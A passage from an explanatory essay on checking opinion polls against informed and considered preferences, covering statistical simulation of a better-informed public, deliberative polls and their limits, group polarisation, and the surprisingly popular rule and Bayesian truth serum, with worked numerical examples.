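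Students might also have doubted that the collective deactivation would happen, which would make it easy to say they wanted it without meaning it. The researchers said they would carry it out if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent on average. Those who thought it more likely were keener on deactivation, the opposite of what one would expect if people had taken the question lightly.

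The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. People willing to consider leaving a platform may be the ones who like it least. Students are also unusually exposed to what their classmates are doing, so adults with scattered friends might feel less trapped. The results show that many people can use a product they would rather nobody had, but not what share of all users do.

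For Instagram, the answer also depends on how one adds up the preferences. Only 46 percent of users would have paid for everyone to leave, so a majority vote might well have kept the platform, but the average valuation slightly favoured leaving. Measured in dollars, the minority who wanted it gone cared more, though those amounts also depend on how much money a student has to spare.

A trap of this kind gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people without the product, because doing so can increase use even if the product doesn't improve. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, making it obvious who doesn't own one. A feature like this could raise sign-ups, daily visits and the price people would demand to leave, even if every user would prefer the company had never introduced it.

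## Checking polls against informed and considered opinion

To check a poll, researchers estimate what the same public would say if it knew more or had thought for longer. They rely on estimates because they can't let voters try out a housing policy before answering a poll about it, whereas they can pay students to leave TikTok for a month. They can calculate the estimate from the answers of people who already know a lot, bring a sample of the public together to study the question, or ask people to predict one another's answers.

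### Simulating a better-informed public

Some political scientists define interests as "fully informed" preferences, which are close to Harsanyi's true preferences. Althaus quotes a demanding version by Jane Mansbridge, in which people would also know what they would learn from living with the consequences of each choice. No survey can provide that knowledge, so the statistical method uses a lower standard, the knowledge of the best-informed respondents.

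Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. The method has four steps.

1. Score each respondent's political knowledge, mainly from factual questions.
2. Fit a model that predicts answers to a policy question from knowledge and from traits such as income and education.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the top level, leave their other traits alone, and predict their answers again.
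4. Average the new predictions and compare the result with the original poll.

With a single trait, the model is

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bK + cT + dKT)))

Here K is knowledge, T is the trait, and a, b, c and d are numbers fitted to the data. The last term lets the effect of knowledge differ between groups. Suppose a survey about a new benefit produces these invented figures.

| | Share who are well informed | Support among the poorly informed | Support among the well informed |
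|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income half of the public | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Higher-income half of the public | 60% | 40% | 30% |

An ordinary poll would find 46 percent support in the lower-income half and 34 percent in the higher-income half, or 40 percent overall. If everyone were well informed, the figures would be 70 and 30 percent, or 50 percent overall. Counting only the well-informed respondents would miss this change. Three quarters of them are in the higher-income half, so their overall support is also 40 percent.

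Althaus found that the public's modest knowledge, and its uneven spread between groups, can significantly distort measures of collective opinion. The distortion doesn't favour one political side. The simulated informed public was more liberal than the real one on social questions such as abortion, but more conservative about the power of government. It was also more willing to get involved abroad but less willing to use force.

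Larry Bartels used a similar method to measure such effects on voting in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten points from the fully informed estimate. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Studies comparing simulation with a very different method have also found modest effects on most totals and large effects on a significant minority of issues. These findings support a position between the two sides in the debate over whether the public's errors cancel.

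The main objection is that well-informed people may differ from others in ways the model leaves out. In the example, knowledge appears to raise support in the lower-income half by 30 points. Suppose 15 of those points exist only because union members follow politics more closely and also like the benefit. Informing the poorly informed people there would then raise their support from 40 to 55 percent, not 70. Support would be 58 percent in the lower-income half and 44 percent overall, instead of 50. Researchers could add union membership to the model, but they can't measure everything that leads people to learn about politics.

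People can also know who controls Congress without knowing what a benefit would cost. Someone who follows politics closely may have learned mainly their party's positions. And if the best-informed respondents share a false belief, the simulated opinions of everyone else will reflect it too.

### How a deliberative poll works

A *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people information instead of simulating its effects. Organisers recruit a representative random sample and ask participants for their opinions. Participants then read arguments for and against each proposal in a briefing that advisers with different views have checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the original questions again.

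According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), organisers train moderators not to express opinions, and participants don't have to reach a shared conclusion. The result is another poll rather than an agreed statement like those the Habermas Machine writes.

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) describes a deliberative poll held in Philadelphia that June. Over a long weekend, 175 registered Pennsylvania voters deliberated, while a control group of 502 answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. The table shows how support changed among the deliberators.

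| Proposal | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 35% → 69% | 30% → 69% | 42% → 72% |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 25% → 50% | 41% → 69% | 9% → 29% |
| Allow in-person early voting for at least 11 days | 61% → 71% | 80% → 86% | 43% → 57% |
| Fund community land trusts for affordable housing | 66% → 44% | 81% → 55% | 54% → 44% |
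| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 45% → 34% | 57% → 50% | 32% → 18% |

Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on all five proposals, but they didn't always move closer together. The gap between them grew from 32 to 40 points on visas and from 25 to 32 on the savings bond. With 175 participants, small changes such as the rise from 68 to 73 percent in support for requiring voter photo ID may be due to chance.

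What people learned plausibly explains some of the changes. Support for free college tuition fell from 60 to 46 percent as participants discussed the effect on university budgets and the financial aid that many lower-income students already receive. The support for Taiwan is harder to interpret, because participants weighed deterrence and the defence of democracy against the risk of escalation, and no fact about present policy settles how to balance those.

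The quality of the result depends on the briefing and the speakers. Walker (2025), in *Support for early voting, voter ID grows among voters*, reported that the Pennsylvania organisers left out the results of one question after journalists noticed errors in the briefing. Many of the election proposals also resembled parts of a bill sponsored by state House speaker Joanna McClinton, whose office worked with the researchers on the discussion prompts and who answered participants' questions. This doesn't show that the results were skewed, but all the participants received the same material, so any slant in it would be a systematic error, like the misleading CCTV footage in the jury example.

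### What changes without any discussion

People may change their answers just because someone asks them twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two online deliberative polls about technology, run in collaboration with Meta. The first, in 2022, had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls. Both polls randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group, which received no briefing.

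In 2022, the control group only filled in the survey twice, yet its opinions became less spread out on 69 of the 71 questions. The deliberators' opinions became less spread out on 43 questions and more spread out on 28. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited discussion with bringing people together when repeated questioning had done more.

Goyal and colleagues also examined whether the order of people's support for a proposal changed. Two people swap if, for example, Ann starts out supporting the proposal more than Bob does and ends up supporting it less. The study's correlations imply that on a typical question in 2022, about 38 percent of pairs swapped among the deliberators and 35 percent among the controls. The deliberators' rate was higher on all but two questions, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that people reconsidered their positions.

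The difference is consistent but small. Most of the swapping also happened among people who never deliberated, which fits Converse's finding that survey answers are unstable. The extra swapping could come from people reconsidering their views or from less steady answers, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

### Why like-minded groups move to extremes

Discussion can also make a group's judgement worse. Sunstein (2004), in *Group Judgments*, describes *group polarisation*, in which a group that already leans one way adopts a more extreme version of that view. American federal judges, for example, vote more ideologically when they sit with other judges appointed by presidents of the same party.

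In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, separately discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less. People's anonymous answers changed too, so they weren't just going along with the others in public.

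Sunstein gives two reasons why groups fail to use what their members know. People withhold contrary information because they defer to what others have said or because they fear disapproval. A group can also become more extreme simply because most of the arguments its members know favor the same side. If six people each know three arguments for a proposal and one against, and no two people know the same argument, together they will hear 18 arguments for it and 6 against. Each person goes from knowing two more arguments for the proposal than against it to knowing 12 more. If three of the six had instead known three arguments against and one for, the group would have heard 12 on each side.

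The Colorado groups consisted of like-minded people who tried to agree on a common answer. Deliberative polls are designed to avoid these conditions. Random assignment usually puts people with different views in the same room, and the briefing supplies arguments that the group might not have thought of. Moderators keep one side from dominating, and participants give their final answers individually.

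In a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund, like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and rules for discussion. This suggests that rules matter even when groups are not mixed. But Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation in which about half reported more polarisation and half reported less.

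Conversations with AI offer some evidence about what other people add to deliberation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. Those in the main group discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and their average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in those polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, didn't measurably change after the AI conversations. Information may be enough to move the average but not to narrow the gap, which may require meeting opponents. But the AI conversations lasted only about ten minutes, so the shorter time may also explain the difference.

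Even in mixed groups, people may move toward the view they hear most in discussion. Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, in which 617 participants from American colleges deliberated in 116 groups. They used a language model to rate how far each statement supported the proposal. When average support in a discussion was one point higher on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's opinion rose by an extra 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who said nothing on the topic, the corresponding rise was 1.2 points.

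This link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples, which suggests that reasons had some influence, but it was no stronger when they introduced new ideas. The event had no control group, and the supportive statements may have reflected changes that the briefing had already caused. If the chance mix of speakers in a room does influence its members, the error is partly noise, and using many rooms reduces it.

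### Whether deliberation uncovers opinions or creates them

A deliberative poll could correct a mistaken answer, as a doctor could correct Ron's belief about his medicine. Someone who stops supporting free tuition after learning how much aid poorer students already get may have wanted to help those students all along. In that case, deliberation uncovered a preference that the first answer expressed badly.

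Participants formed other opinions only during deliberation. In Pennsylvania, most had seemed unfamiliar with ranked-choice voting, and the share who agreed that it is too complicated rose from 16 to 46 percent. In the 2022 technology poll, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among deliberators and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among controls. These opinions aren't worse for being new, since something can affect people's interests even if they have never thought about it. But a different briefing might have led participants to form different opinions.

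Organisers could test whether a poll's results depend on one set of briefing materials by running the poll several times with separately written briefings, much as Music Lab ran the same chart eight times. If the results agreed, that would be less likely.

The new opinions may not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed 523 registered voters who had deliberated for a weekend in Dallas in September 2019, along with 844 controls. On 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals, the average positions of participating Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer over the weekend, while the controls hardly changed. Ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back, and the effect on their policy views, measured against the controls, appeared to have vanished.

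Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as a consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, and they return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good defence if participants forgot sound reasons, but if the setting had only swayed them temporarily, their earlier opinions may have been a better guide. Elster's test can't show which happened, because going home changed both what people heard and what they remembered.

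The difference in voting lasted longer. Shortly before the 2020 election, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, and the controls did by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which may have outlasted the change in policy views. But people willing to spend a weekend deliberating may have differed from the controls in ways that affected their votes. Even if deliberation caused the whole difference, the change in votes doesn't show that the participants' considered views on policy survived.

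### Asking people to predict one another

A group can also pool its members' knowledge without discussion, as the crowd guessing the weight of Galton's ox did, but simple pooling fails when most people make the same mistake.

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the *surprisingly popular* rule as a remedy in 2017. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

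Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 65 of them say yes.

| | Number of people | Average prediction of how many will say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 65 | 80% |
| Say no | 35 | 71% |

People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others get it wrong, so they predict that a large share will answer yes. On average, people predict that about 77 percent will answer yes, but only 65 percent do. The correct answer, no, is therefore surprisingly popular, with 35 percent of the answers compared with a predicted 23 percent.

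The rule works because nobody is completely sure of the answer. In this example, people think 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65 percent if it weren't, so everyone predicts something in between. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share of yes answers will be 65 percent, below all the predictions. If it is, the share will be 90 percent, above all of them. Either way, the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted.

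Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, including ones about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. But it works only if people can predict reasonably well how others will answer. If only one person in a hundred knows the truth, predictions that are off by a few percentage points can hide that person's answer.

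### Rewarding honest answers

Prelec's earlier *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) uses the same two questions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Part of each person's score depends on their answer.

answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer / typical predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the typical prediction is the geometric mean, a kind of average. Suppose 40 percent of people say they would pay higher taxes for a new riverfront, and everyone predicted 30 percent. Saying yes then earns ln(0.40 / 0.30), or about 0.29 points, while saying no earns ln(0.60 / 0.70), or about −0.15. A second score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict carefully.

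People have a reason to answer honestly because they tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think. In the Pennsylvania example, people who said yes expected more yes answers than those who said no. Someone who sincerely holds a view will therefore expect it to be more common than others predict, which makes the sincere answer seem like the best choice. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about the population and draw the same conclusions from holding the same view.

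Those assumptions are doubtful for many preferences. An opera lover with no musical friends may know that the taste is rare and may estimate its popularity no higher than other people do. The truth serum also rewards honest answers even when they are unwise, so Ron could earn a good score by truthfully reporting that he wants the wrong drug. If a survey about sensitive opinions gives different results with and without the reward, there is usually no independent record to show which answers are more honest.

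The surprisingly popular rule has a deeper problem with preferences because it assumes that the same answer is correct for everyone. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people gained slightly from option A and 40 gained much more from B. If people predicted that 30 percent would choose B, B would win because its actual share of 40 percent was higher than predicted. If they predicted 50 percent, A would win, although nobody's interests had changed.

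Predictions about others can still help in a poll on preferences, because they can show that people misjudge what others think. For example, users of the engagement feed on Bluesky overestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts. Pollsters can also apply the surprisingly popular rule to the factual beliefs behind a preference, such as whether a drug cures pneumonia.

### What each method assumes about interests

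| Method | What it changes | What it assumes about interests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Everyone's estimated knowledge | People with the same measured traits would want the same things if they knew as much |
| Deliberative poll | Information, time and company | Balanced discussion brings people closer to what would serve them |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Which answer wins | One answer is correct for everyone |
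| Bayesian truth serum | The reward for each answer | People's honest answers already reflect their interests |

The assumptions matter most for people who have learned to expect little, such as the forty in the case where they rated B only 0.2 because they had gone without it for so long. A simulation assigns them the views of the best-informed people like them, who may also have gone without B and lowered their hopes. The truth serum encourages them to report the 0.2 honestly. The surprisingly popular rule could pick B only if more people supported it than people had predicted.

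A deliberative poll has a better chance of changing their minds, because they could hear from people who already have B. But they might also defer to the more confident sixty. Mansbridge's standard requires them to know what living with B would be like, and in a weekend of discussion they can only hear it described. Giving some of the forty B for a few months and then asking them again would come closer to meeting that standard, much as the Facebook deactivation experiment let people try life without the platform.
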